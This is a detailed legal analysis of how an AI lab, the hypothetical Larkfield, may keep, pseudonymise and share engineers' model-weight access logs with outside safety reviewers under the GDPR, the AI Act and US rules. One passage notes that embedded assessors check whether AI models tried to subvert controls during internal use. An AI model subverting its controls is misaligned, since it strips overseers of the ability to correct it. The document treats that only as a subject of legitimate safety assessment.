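CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), the French authority's recommendation on logging, suggests keeping logs for six months to a year. The CNIL reasons that security depends mostly on analysing entries in real time or soon afterwards, while a large store of old entries attracts attackers and misuse. It used the same range in its 2026 recommendation on web filters, according to Mondaq. The CNIL accepts up to three years in most cases where an employer can show that staff might misuse a system's data and seriously harm the people it describes, and has a documented routine for checking.

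The recommendation isn't binding and covers systems that hold personal data, such as customer files, so it applies to model weights only by analogy. The ordinary retention range suits weights fairly well, because spotting an intruder takes about as long whatever the files contain, but the three-year option suits them poorly, because it is meant to protect people whose data is in the database and a weight file isn't a database of people.

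Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is stricter. It normally lets employers keep email metadata, such as sender, recipient, time and size, for no more than 21 days without a union agreement or a permit from the labour inspectorate. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025) applied this rule to the Lombardy Region, which had kept email metadata for 90 days and a record of every website its staff visited for 365 days. The Region argued that skilled attackers can stay in a network for months or years, leaving many small traces that make sense only when viewed together. It had also split the browsing data among three suppliers, none of which could identify an employee on its own.

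The Garante credited the Region for the split but still found the browsing log disproportionate. It ordered the Region to cut the retention period to 90 days, anonymise anything it kept longer, encrypt the names and normally check a whole department before looking at one person's computer. The Region had signed union agreements during the investigation, but these did not make it lawful to keep a year of browsing data. DLA Piper (2025) puts the fine at €50,000, half of it for the browsing log, and thinks a private company would have paid considerably more.

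A lab would make the same argument about patient attackers, and its case would be better because an access event log contains only work, while browsing logs reveal private interests. But the Region reported that no alert in the previous 12 months had required it to identify anyone, which can't have helped its case for keeping a year of traceable data. Larkfield should record how old the entries were each time an investigator used the log. If nobody ever needs entries older than four months, Larkfield will find it hard to justify keeping them for twelve.

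Larkfield's strongest reason for keeping access events for 12 months is that a thief might copy the model's forty files at a rate of one a week. A six-month log would never contain more than about 26 of those reads at once. The command log, which shows the copying itself, goes back only 90 days and would contain about 13. Larkfield could track the rest without keeping a year of commands by recording which of the forty files each account has copied, but not when. This tally would still be personal data and need its own deletion date, but it wouldn't show when employees take breaks.

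### A reviewer who arrives in month nine

Suppose Larkfield had chosen to keep logs for six months. If logging started on 1 January and a reviewer arrived at the end of September, the entries from January to March would be gone.

| Reviewer's question | April to September | January to March |
|---|---|---|
| Who read a certain file on a certain day? | The entry shows it | Unknown, unless an investigation file contains the entry |
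| Did a second person approve every read? | The reviewer can check each entry | Larkfield's monthly count of reads without approval |
| Did one account gradually copy all forty files? | Only partly, from recent commands | Only if Larkfield kept the tally |
| Did the security team follow up alerts? | Alert records, checked against the entries | Alert records without names |

Larkfield has to calculate the monthly counts before it deletes the entries. The reviewer can then test the method by recalculating the counts for April to September. If all six match, the three older counts become more believable, although Larkfield could still have falsified them.

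Deleting detailed logs matters mainly because reviewers can then no longer answer new questions. If a reviewer learns in September that someone stole an engineer's password in February, a six-month log no longer covers the theft, and the monthly count can't show what the thief opened. An annual review would always lack detailed logs for half the year, so a lab that keeps them for six months should invite reviewers at least twice a year.

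### Incidents and legal claims

The CNIL accepts longer retention periods when an employer has a legal duty to keep logs, needs them for litigation or is analysing an attack, including one it suspects only because it has learned more about a threat. If a software supplier announced in November that attackers had been able to enter the weight servers since February, Larkfield could stop deleting those servers' entries until it had finished its analysis. It couldn't recover entries it had already deleted, which is the best argument against a very short retention period.

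Article 17 of the GDPR lets an employer refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. If Larkfield dismissed engineer u-2291 over the twelve copied files, the engineer would normally have three weeks to challenge the dismissal in a German court. Larkfield could keep the relevant entries until the three weeks had passed or, if the engineer sued, until the case ended. It might also need some of the other engineers' entries to show what normal reading looks like, but it would only need to identify those engineers by code.

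The mere possibility of a legal claim isn't enough to justify keeping logs. The CNIL says employers can't justify a retention period solely by how long prosecutors have to bring charges for misuse of the data. Otherwise an employer could keep everything for years, since any entry might one day prove an offence.

Larkfield has servers in California, and American courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. But the GDPR's "legal obligation" ground covers only duties under EU or member state law, so Larkfield would have to rely on legitimate interests to preserve its Munich entries, and keep only those relevant to the lawsuit.

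### Deleting entries from a tamper-evident log

A reviewer wants proof that nobody has edited the log, but Larkfield has to delete parts of it. A chain of hashes lets Larkfield delete those parts and still provide the proof. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash.

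1. When an engineer reads a weight file, the system adds a long random number to the log entry and calculates a hash of the two together.
2. It combines this hash with the previous link in the chain and hashes the pair. The result is the next link.
3. Every evening, Larkfield sends the newest link to an outside time-stamping service.
4. After 12 months, Larkfield erases the entry and its random number but keeps the hash.

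A reviewer can recalculate the chain from the remaining hashes and compare it with the links held outside Larkfield. If they match, nobody has removed, inserted or reordered entries since Larkfield sent those links. The chain also shows how many entries there were, so in the month-nine example the reviewer could check the January count. If an investigation file contains an old entry along with its random number, the reviewer can confirm that the entry is genuine.

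The chain can't show what the erased entries contained or whether the system recorded every read. If an administrator switched logging off for a night, the chain would still look intact. Without the outside copy, Larkfield could rewrite an entry and recalculate every later link. The CNIL's advice to sign and time-stamp logs as soon as a system creates them serves a similar purpose.

If the hash were computed without a random number, it would almost certainly still be personal data after the log entry was deleted, because log entries are easy to guess. Forty engineers, forty files and 86,400 seconds give about 138 million combinations for one day. If the other fields are predictable, an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches. When the hash includes a random number and Larkfield has destroyed that number, nobody can test a guess, and the hash is probably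 no longer personal data. That holds only if no backup, investigator or reviewer still has the entry with its number, and if the chain doesn't store a user code next to the hash.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has discussed a new GDPR article that could clarify when someone is identifiable by "means reasonably likely to be used". The article would also require the European Data Protection Board to give an opinion on anonymisation.

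Larkfield could instead encrypt each day's entries with a separate key, build the chain from the encrypted entries and destroy each key after 12 months. This suits storage that doesn't allow overwriting, which the CNIL suggests for logs, and also makes forgotten backups unreadable. But the encrypted text still contains the information, so a leftover copy of a key would make that day's entries readable again. Erasing the entries is safer where the storage allows it.

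### Why a security log may not become a performance record

Under Article 5, an employer may not reuse personal data in a way incompatible with the purpose it collected them for. The CNIL warns that any use of logs beyond security may break this rule. Unless the employee consents or a specific law allows the new use, Article 6(4) requires the employer to consider the link between the original and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person and the safeguards.

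Suppose a manager asks for the times of each engineer's first and last read of the day to prepare annual reviews. This request fails on every point. Rating diligence is unrelated to catching thieves. The engineers got their access on the understanding that the log was for security, and Larkfield promised in the Munich agreement not to use it to assess performance. The times may hint at an illness, and a bad review may cost someone a bonus. Replacing names with codes would not protect the engineers, because a review has to identify the person. If the storage team asks which files engineers load most often so that it can make them load faster, Larkfield can supply counts without names, with no consequences for anyone.

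In a very similar example from the ICO, an employer records connections to the office network to see whether it has enough workspaces. The ICO says the employer should not reuse the records to manage performance without a new lawful basis and without reassessing necessity and proportionality.

The CNIL fined the Paris transport operator RATP €400,000 after it put employees' strike days into their evaluation files, according to CDG 61, a French public service body. An employer may well need strike data to calculate pay, but not to judge someone's work. In Italy, an employee learned during a disciplinary procedure that the employer had recorded visits to Facebook and YouTube. Global Referral Group reports that the Garante fined the employer €84,000 and held that even a union agreement does not permit indiscriminate monitoring. The employees suing Meta allege that it similarly reused activity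 data to select people for layoffs.

When covert monitoring turns up information unrelated to the investigation, the ICO tells employers to disregard and destroy it unless no employer could reasonably ignore it. An analyst investigating a download should therefore disregard evidence of a long lunch but report a threat of violence.

### What engineers may see

Article 15 of the GDPR gives employees the right to a copy of their own data, normally within a month. Engineer u-2291 could ask for a record of every read logged under that code, with the times, the stated reasons and any alerts. Larkfield might have to hide who approved each request, because a copy must not harm other people's rights. The ICO advises employers who are choosing a monitoring system to consider how easily it can find one person's data.

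Engineers may also want to know who has looked at their entries. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank employee who was also a customer learned that colleagues had viewed his customer data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had done so, but could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights. An engineer who suspects a manager of using the log to check attendance could therefore ask Larkfield for the dates and purposes of the searches.

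The GDPR allows national exceptions for investigations. In the UK, an employer can withhold data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. German law protects information that must stay secret because of someone else's overriding interests, such as the identity of a colleague who reported a theft. If an engineer asked for their data on the second day of a justified covert recording, Larkfield could probably withhold the recording temporarily, but it would have little reason to withhold last month's routine entries. The ICO warns that an employer may also have to disclose data from covert monitoring.

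At present, an employee's motive for requesting their data doesn't matter. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing this as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the draft quoted by Mondaq, a controller could charge a fee or refuse if someone abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The controller would still have to prove the abuse, but only to a "reasonable level".

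The Commission has promised to "stress-test" the EU's digital rules throughout its current term to keep them fit for innovation and competitiveness, and calls the package a first step. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had requested their data to learn how the company's software matched, priced and rated them, and an Amsterdam appeal court ordered disclosure in 2023. Under the proposal, Uber could have objected that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute.

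The study comes from a body close to the unions, and nobody can be sure how a court would have applied a rule that didn't exist at the time. Mondaq considers the practical effect speculative, since the exception would require actual abuse. But an employee whose request was unjustifiably refused would still lose time and perhaps need a lawyer, while the employer kept the evidence. EDRi (2026), a European digital rights network, objects that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing. A Larkfield engineer dismissed after parental leave could partly avoid the problem by asking whether managers had misused the access event log, which is a data protection question even if the answer also helps in a dismissal case.

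The current rule still applies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments proposed there.

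### Software that scores staff for insider risk

Larkfield might want software that combines night-time reads, failed commands and a recent resignation into a risk score for each engineer. The GDPR calls this profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability or behavior. Profiling is lawful if it meets the usual requirements, but Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal or similarly significant effect. An employer may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents.

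A decision can count as automated even if a person makes the final call. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. If Larkfield suspended nearly everyone who scored above 80, the score would probably count as the decision.

Turki describes a case that resembles insider-risk scoring. Uber's systems flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human involvement for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Larkfield's analysts would therefore need to see the log entries behind a score, hear the engineer before any lasting consequence, and be free to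 overrule the software. A court might well doubt that the analysts were free to do so if they had confirmed 200 scores out of 200.

The Commission also proposed to let automated decisions count as necessary for a contract even when a person could make them. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that this would have strengthened Uber's position. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early Council draft dropped the change.

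The AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems. Those listed in Annex III include AI used for dismissal decisions or for monitoring and evaluating staff performance and behavior. A trained model that produces insider-risk scores is AI under the Act, but a fixed rule, such as the alert for more than ten files a day, probably isn't, because people wrote the whole rule. The model is very likely to be high-risk, because Larkfield would use its scores to decide whom to investigate and perhaps dismiss, even if it argued that the model evaluates only security and not performance. The Act's recitals make allowances for pure cybersecurity tools in biometrics and critical infrastructure, but not in employment. The exemption for systems that do minor or preparatory tasks doesn't help either, since it never covers profiling.

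The duties were due to start in August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports a 7 May deal on new fixed dates, and the amendment took effect in July. The duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list now start on 2 December 2027, the date given in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. From then on, Larkfield would have to tell engineers that it uses such a system to help make decisions about them, assign trained people to oversee it and normally keep the system's own logs for at least six months. Those logs would contain data about the engineers, so they would need a deletion date.

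Since February 2025, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines also treat the way someone types as biometric data, so a tool that inferred anger from it would be illegal.

Larkfield could get much of the security benefit by ranking downloads instead of engineers. The software would compare each large read with the schedule of planned evaluations and show analysts the ones that didn't match, without keeping a score for any account. It should not compare a read with the same engineer's past habits, because that would move it back toward profiling and the kind of continuous statistics that Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected for insurance staff.

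## When a lab may show identifiable logs to an outside reviewer

A lab that records and stores its logs lawfully can still break the law by showing them to an outsider. Under the GDPR, making personal data available is processing in its own right, even if the reviewer only views it on a screen. The disclosure therefore needs its own purpose and legal ground, and the lab must be able to explain why the reviewer needs names.

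Suppose Larkfield invites a US nonprofit in February 2027 to check whether engineers follow the approval rule. The nonprofit works with coded entries and finds fourteen reads whose request and approval came from the same laptop. Two engineers may have shared the laptop, or one may have used the other's account to approve their own requests. The nonprofit asks for both engineers' names so it can interview them.

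### A separate reason for showing names

Larkfield collected the entries to detect and investigate unauthorised copying. An outside check of whether its controls work is closely linked to that purpose, so the disclosure would probably pass the compatibility test, which a manager's request for attendance times fails. The case for disclosure is weakest on its effect on the two engineers, because someone outside the company would learn that they are suspected of breaking the approval rule. Larkfield can avoid most of the argument over compatibility by naming outside review as a purpose before it starts logging.

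The legal ground would be legitimate interests. Larkfield has an interest in proving that its security promises are true, and anyone a stolen model could harm has an interest in finding out whether they are. The GDPR's ground for tasks in the public interest requires the task to have a basis in EU or member state law, which an invitation from Larkfield doesn't provide.

Most requests for names will fail the necessity test, since a reviewer can answer many questions from coded entries. The fourteen reads are a stronger reason than most to ask for names. Larkfield could let the nonprofit speak to the two engineers by phone without naming them, but then the nonprofit would have to trust Larkfield to pick the right people. Larkfield could defend giving the nonprofit two names out of forty, but not the key to all the codes.

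### When a reviewer makes names a condition

The closest official guidance covers monitoring requested by customers. According to the ICO, an employer can't justify monitoring workers solely because a customer makes it a condition of business. In the ICO's example, an insurer wants to check that an employer bills correctly for its workers' hours and services, so the insurer proposes to monitor their computer activity and produce a report on each worker. The insurer would have to justify this level of detail and consider reports that identify nobody. The employer has to examine its own duties before the monitoring starts. If it isn't confident that the monitoring would meet them, it should refuse and discuss alternatives.

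This guidance applies directly if a safety reviewer asks for new recording. If the nonprofit refused to approve Larkfield's security until the company recorded every engineer's sessions, that demand would not strengthen a weak case for session recording. The guidance fits less well if the reviewer asks to see a log that Larkfield already keeps for good reasons. The engineers' activity is then already on record, and the only new intrusion is that someone else reads it.

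A safety reviewer protects the public, whereas the insurer was protecting its money. That difference matters when weighing the interests, but it doesn't show that the reviewer needs names. The reviewer may also distrust totals prepared by the company it is checking. The insurer had reason for distrust too, since it wanted to catch incorrect bills, and the ICO still expected it to consider reports without names. If the nonprofit doesn't trust Larkfield's totals, Larkfield can let it calculate them from coded entries.

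The guidance is British, but a German authority would probably reach the same result through the GDPR's necessity test.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with their assessors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

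*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples of these categories, but not data about Anthropic's own staff. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This helps a reviewer, but an account like an employee's may also give access to chat channels, calendars and staff directories that nobody has decided the reviewer needs.

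OpenAI gave its assessors less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

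Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could well reveal problems that nobody mentions in an interview, but they could also reveal who is ill or quarrelling with a manager, so a data protection authority would probably welcome the restriction. As a compromise, a lab could search the messages for agreed terms while the assessor watches, and show only the results.

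*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the "employee discussions and attestation" section of OpenAI's protocol. Apollo may publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule mainly protects OpenAI against inaccurate or careless remarks. It could even expose an employee, because OpenAI has to learn what someone told Apollo before it can attest to it, and may then guess who it was.

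Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December, after OpenAI screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. The post lists no terms about employee data. If the findings named an engineer, OpenAI would need a reason to show that name to the committee as well.

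These assessments examine how models behave and the safeguards around them, not who accessed the weights. They can still involve records of what employees do at work. One of Apollo's questions is whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, and records of that use probably include what employees typed.

### Whether the reviewer is a processor or a controller

A lab might prefer its reviewer to be a processor, because a processor follows the lab's instructions and needs no legal ground of its own. But if Larkfield could tell the nonprofit which entries to examine, the review would be less independent and outsiders would have little reason to trust its conclusions. Writing "processor" in the contract wouldn't settle the nonprofit's legal role, because authorities and courts consider who actually decides why and how to use the data.

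In guidelines from 2021, the European Data Protection Board gives the example of an accounting firm that audits a company's books. The firm is a controller if it decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep them, but a processor if the client gives it very detailed instructions and the law imposes no specific duties on it. The ICO similarly considers a supplier likely to be a controller if it uses workers' data for its own purposes.

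By this test, METR is probably a controller for any staff data it uses in its assessments of Anthropic. It works on Anthropic's laptops, but it publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can't block. Goodfire may be closer to a processor. According to the description Mowshowitz quotes, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety.

As a controller, Larkfield's nonprofit is responsible for its own mistakes and needs its own legal ground, which would again be legitimate interests. However, the GDPR may not apply to a US organisation without an office in the EU, so Larkfield has to write the main duties into the contract. If the two organisations decide together which entries to examine and why, they may be joint controllers. If they are, they must agree who will answer the engineers' requests for their data.

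### What the engineers must be told

Under Article 13, Larkfield must tell its engineers who receives their data, or at least what kind of recipient, and whether the data leave the EU. If outside review is a new purpose, Larkfield must tell them before the first disclosure. A general notice would be clear enough if it said "independent reviewers of our weight security, including reviewers in the United States."

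An engineer who asks is generally entitled to know exactly who received their logs. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man asked the Austrian postal service who had received his data, and it named only types of customer. The EU's Court of Justice held that a person can demand the recipients' actual identity unless the controller can't identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Larkfield therefore couldn't withhold the nonprofit's name from a Munich engineer who asked, even if the review itself were confidential.

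Larkfield doesn't have to warn the two engineers individually before it gives the nonprofit their names, provided its general notice covers such disclosures. An early warning would give them time to agree on a story, so Larkfield can wait and tell them when it invites them to the interview. If the GDPR applies to the nonprofit, the nonprofit must also inform the engineers, normally within a month, unless they already have the information.

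The engineers' right to object could matter if, for example, one of them had applied for a job at the nonprofit or ended a relationship with one of its analysts. Larkfield could usually solve the problem by asking for a different analyst.

### Confidentiality terms that protect staff

Labs have used redaction mainly to protect their own secrets. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

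The chair of the UK House of Commons business committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for these redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report because it was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. White did not give staff privacy as a reason in the letter.

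Larkfield should put employees' names in a separate redaction category. With a single broad right to redact, readers can't tell whether a blacked-out line hides a person's name or an awkward fact. With a separate category, the nonprofit could report that Larkfield removed six names and no findings. A public report seldom needs names, but it needs careful wording even without them, because a description like "an administrator in Munich" could fit only two people.

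The contract should also keep the names inside Larkfield. A reviewer that worked for several labs and kept the names of everyone who can open their weights would be an attractive target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

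The nonprofit could therefore read the two names on a Larkfield machine, use them for the interviews and leave its notes on that machine. The contract would require it to delete any copies, as the Munich agreement already requires, and to report any leak immediately. It would also forbid the nonprofit to use the names for anything else or pass them on. These terms should not stop the nonprofit from telling a regulator about a serious danger, which it can normally do without naming the engineers.

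In Britain, the ICO advises employers who plan to monitor messages to consider the common law duty of confidence they owe to workers. If a lab showed a London engineer's chat messages to an outside reviewer without good reason, the engineer might rely on that duty as well as on the UK GDPR.

### Invited reviewers, Illinois auditors and the EU's AI Office

So far, Larkfield has invited the nonprofit by choice. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the law covers Larkfield, the company must be audited from 2028, and it may assume that this legal obligation is a ground for showing the auditor its Munich logs.

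A lab can't use an American duty to disclose identifiable logs as its legal obligation under the GDPR, just as it can't use an American duty to preserve evidence, because Article 6(3) accepts only duties under EU or member state law. The UK version likewise requires a duty under domestic law. An employer relying on such a duty doesn't have to balance its interests against its employees', and the employees have no right to object. The limit makes sense because a European parliament has already weighed those interests and European courts can review the result. If any foreign statute had the same effect, the Illinois legislature could reduce the protection of engineers in Munich, who have no vote in Illinois.

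The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law, requires listed companies to have a procedure for complaints about their accounts. In 2006, the Article 29 Working Party held that this duty did not count as a legal obligation in Europe. It accepted that a company could have a legitimate interest in complying, as long as the company protected the people the complaints were about.

Larkfield would have to treat the Illinois audit the same way. Its interest in obeying the law is strong, but it must still show that the auditor needs each kind of data, and its engineers may object. The simplest solution would be to show the auditor the names of the 18 San Francisco engineers and use codes for the 22 in Munich and London. If the auditor needed to know which engineer a Munich code stood for, Larkfield would have to justify disclosing that name separately. A conflict would arise only if Illinois required every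 name, and Larkfield should raise this with the auditor well before 2028.

A political pledge is an even weaker basis for sharing identifiable logs than a foreign statute. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge may help explain why a lab wants an outside review, but it creates no legal obligation under the GDPR.

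Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, request documents and any further information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Because providers of the most capable models must protect them adequately against theft, the Commission could ask for logs of who accessed the model weights. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and, if necessary, appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

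A formal request under Article 91 creates a duty under EU law, so Larkfield's parent, as the provider of the model, could rely on a legal obligation as its ground for showing the logs. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and specify the information required. An informal conversation with the AI Office creates no such duty, so Larkfield should wait for a formal request before it shows anyone names on this ground.

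Even then, the AI Office can't ask for everything. In *SS* (2022), the Latvian tax authority demanded data about everyone who advertised cars on an online portal. The EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may request only the data it needs for a specific purpose, covering no longer a period than is strictly necessary. By the same reasoning, a request for every Larkfield entry since 2025 would need a more specific purpose than a general interest in cybersecurity. The Commission must also follow the EU institutions' own data protection regulation and the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

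| Reviewer | Legal ground for Munich names | Can an engineer object? | Can Larkfield refuse names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit invited by Larkfield | Legitimate interests | Yes | Yes, but the nonprofit may report the refusal |
| Auditor required by Illinois | Legitimate interests | Yes | It must refuse names the auditor doesn't need; whether Illinois accepts this is uncertain |
| AI Office, after a formal request | Legal obligation | No | Only by challenging the request |

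Voluntary review could eventually get a firmer legal basis in Europe. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If the EU required labs to give evaluators access, labs could use the legal-obligation ground for the data that law covered. Until then, an invited reviewer has no stronger legal claim to see the name of an engineer in Munich than an Illinois auditor has.

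### From Munich to California and on to the reviewer

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. Larkfield makes two such transfers when its German subsidiary sends the Munich entries to the parent company in California and the parent then shows them to a US reviewer. Both steps need protection, even if the reviewer is in the same building as the parent.

For the first step, Larkfield can use the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Since July 2023, the European Commission has accepted that US companies certified under it protect European data adequately. The parent must state that its certification covers personnel data and agree to cooperate with European data protection authorities. A UK extension covers the London entries.

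The nonprofit probably can't certify itself under the framework, which is open only to organisations under the jurisdiction of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Transportation. The FTC's jurisdiction mostly doesn't extend to nonprofits, so METR and Transluce would face the same obstacle. Larkfield's parent can still give the nonprofit access if their contract limits use of the data to specified purposes and requires the same level of protection as the framework.

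In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a request by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, to annul the framework. The court judged the framework on the facts of 2023, so it did not consider President Trump's later removal of members of the US board that oversees privacy in intelligence work. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020, so a lab would be unwise to depend on the framework alone.

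The usual alternative is a set of standard contractual clauses that the Commission published in 2021. One version covers transfers between two controllers. The sender and recipient sign the clauses without changing them, and the recipient promises, among other things, to tell the sender if an authority demands the data. Before signing, the parties must also assess whether US law would let the recipient keep its promises. The Commission wrote the clauses for recipients to whom the GDPR doesn't already apply, so they suit the nonprofit better than Larkfield's parent, which is already subject to the GDPR when it logs the Munich engineers' activity.

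If the framework no longer applied, moving the Munich entries to a server in Frankfurt would not solve Larkfield's problem while the nonprofit read them from San Francisco. The European Data Protection Board treats remote access from outside the EU as a transfer. A reviewer who travelled to Munich and took home only conclusions without personal data would come closer to avoiding a transfer.

### Orders from foreign authorities

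When a foreign court or authority orders a company to hand over personal data, Article 48 of the GDPR allows the order to be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

Article 48 covers orders from authorities, so it wouldn't apply to a request from a private Illinois auditor. It would apply if the auditor complained and an Illinois authority then ordered the German subsidiary to produce the names. Even then, under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board finalised in 2025, a company can disclose data if no suitable treaty exists, provided it has a legal ground under Article 6 and a valid basis for the transfer.

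In practice, the article protects Larkfield's German subsidiary better than the log. The entries are on servers in California, and an American court can put pressure on the parent there without asking anyone in Germany to enforce its order. The parent might have to choose between breaking American law and breaking the GDPR. It would avoid much of this risk if the list that links Munich codes to names stayed in Munich, under the subsidiary's control.

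### How American audit inspectors obtain European data

A similar conflict arose over financial audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the US. Many of these firms are European. Their working papers name the auditors and often the client's employees, and European secrecy and data protection rules made it difficult for the firms to give these papers to the PCAOB.

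The regulators solved the problem by negotiating agreements with each other. The PCAOB reached one with its British counterpart in 2011 and one with its French counterpart in 2013. An EU directive lets national audit regulators transfer working papers to a foreign authority if the European Commission has recognised that authority as adequate and the two sides have agreed on how to cooperate. Under Article 46 of the GDPR, public bodies can also protect the personal data in such transfers through an administrative arrangement, if a data protection authority approves it.

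The European Data Protection Board assessed a draft arrangement between the French regulator and the PCAOB in February 2021. The draft limited the purposes for which the PCAOB could use the data, restricted further sharing and gave the people named in the papers a way to assert their rights. The inspectors can therefore see real names without relying on the accounting firm's consent or its staff contracts.

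Inspectors of audit papers and reviewers of lab logs both need to check a company's work independently, and both find European employees' names in the records. But the arrangement for sharing audit papers depends on having a public body on each side. An Illinois auditor will probably be a private firm, so it couldn't sign one. A state regulator perhaps could, but no EU law assigns a European authority to collect weight-access logs and pass them to Illinois. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement, which might one day provide a starting point.

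An agreement between regulators may also come too late. The PCAOB needed about nine years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to reach the British agreement and more than ten to reach the French one. The first Illinois audits are little more than a year away. Regulators who started talking now could build on the audit agreements, but Larkfield can't plan on having a new agreement by 2028.

Larkfield can copy one part of the audit agreements, under which the American inspector gets data through a European regulator. Its two keyholders in Munich could play a similar role by deciding whether to release the names behind the fourteen reads. They are less independent than a regulator because Larkfield chooses one of them. The contract should therefore let the nonprofit publish that it asked for two names, the reason it gave, and whether Larkfield refused.

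## What a reviewer can check when names are removed

A reviewer can answer most questions about access to model weights without knowing any engineer's name. Larkfield can replace the names with codes, let the nonprofit check every entry, and release a name only when the codes aren't enough to answer a specific question. The main weakness is that it is hard to keep anyone anonymous in a group of forty people.

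### How an engineer becomes a code

Under *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a controller must change the data, store whatever could undo the change somewhere else, and keep that information away from the people who work with the coded data. Larkfield could do this as follows.

1. The two keyholders in Munich each generate a long random string. A program combines the strings into one secret key, so neither keyholder can use it alone.
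2. The program feeds the key, an engineer's personnel number and the name of the review into a one-way function. The same engineer always gets the same code, such as c-7F3A, and nobody without the key can calculate it or trace it back.
3. The program puts codes in place of all user and laptop numbers, including the approver's. It also drops the office and reduces the stated reason to a category, because free text can give a person away.
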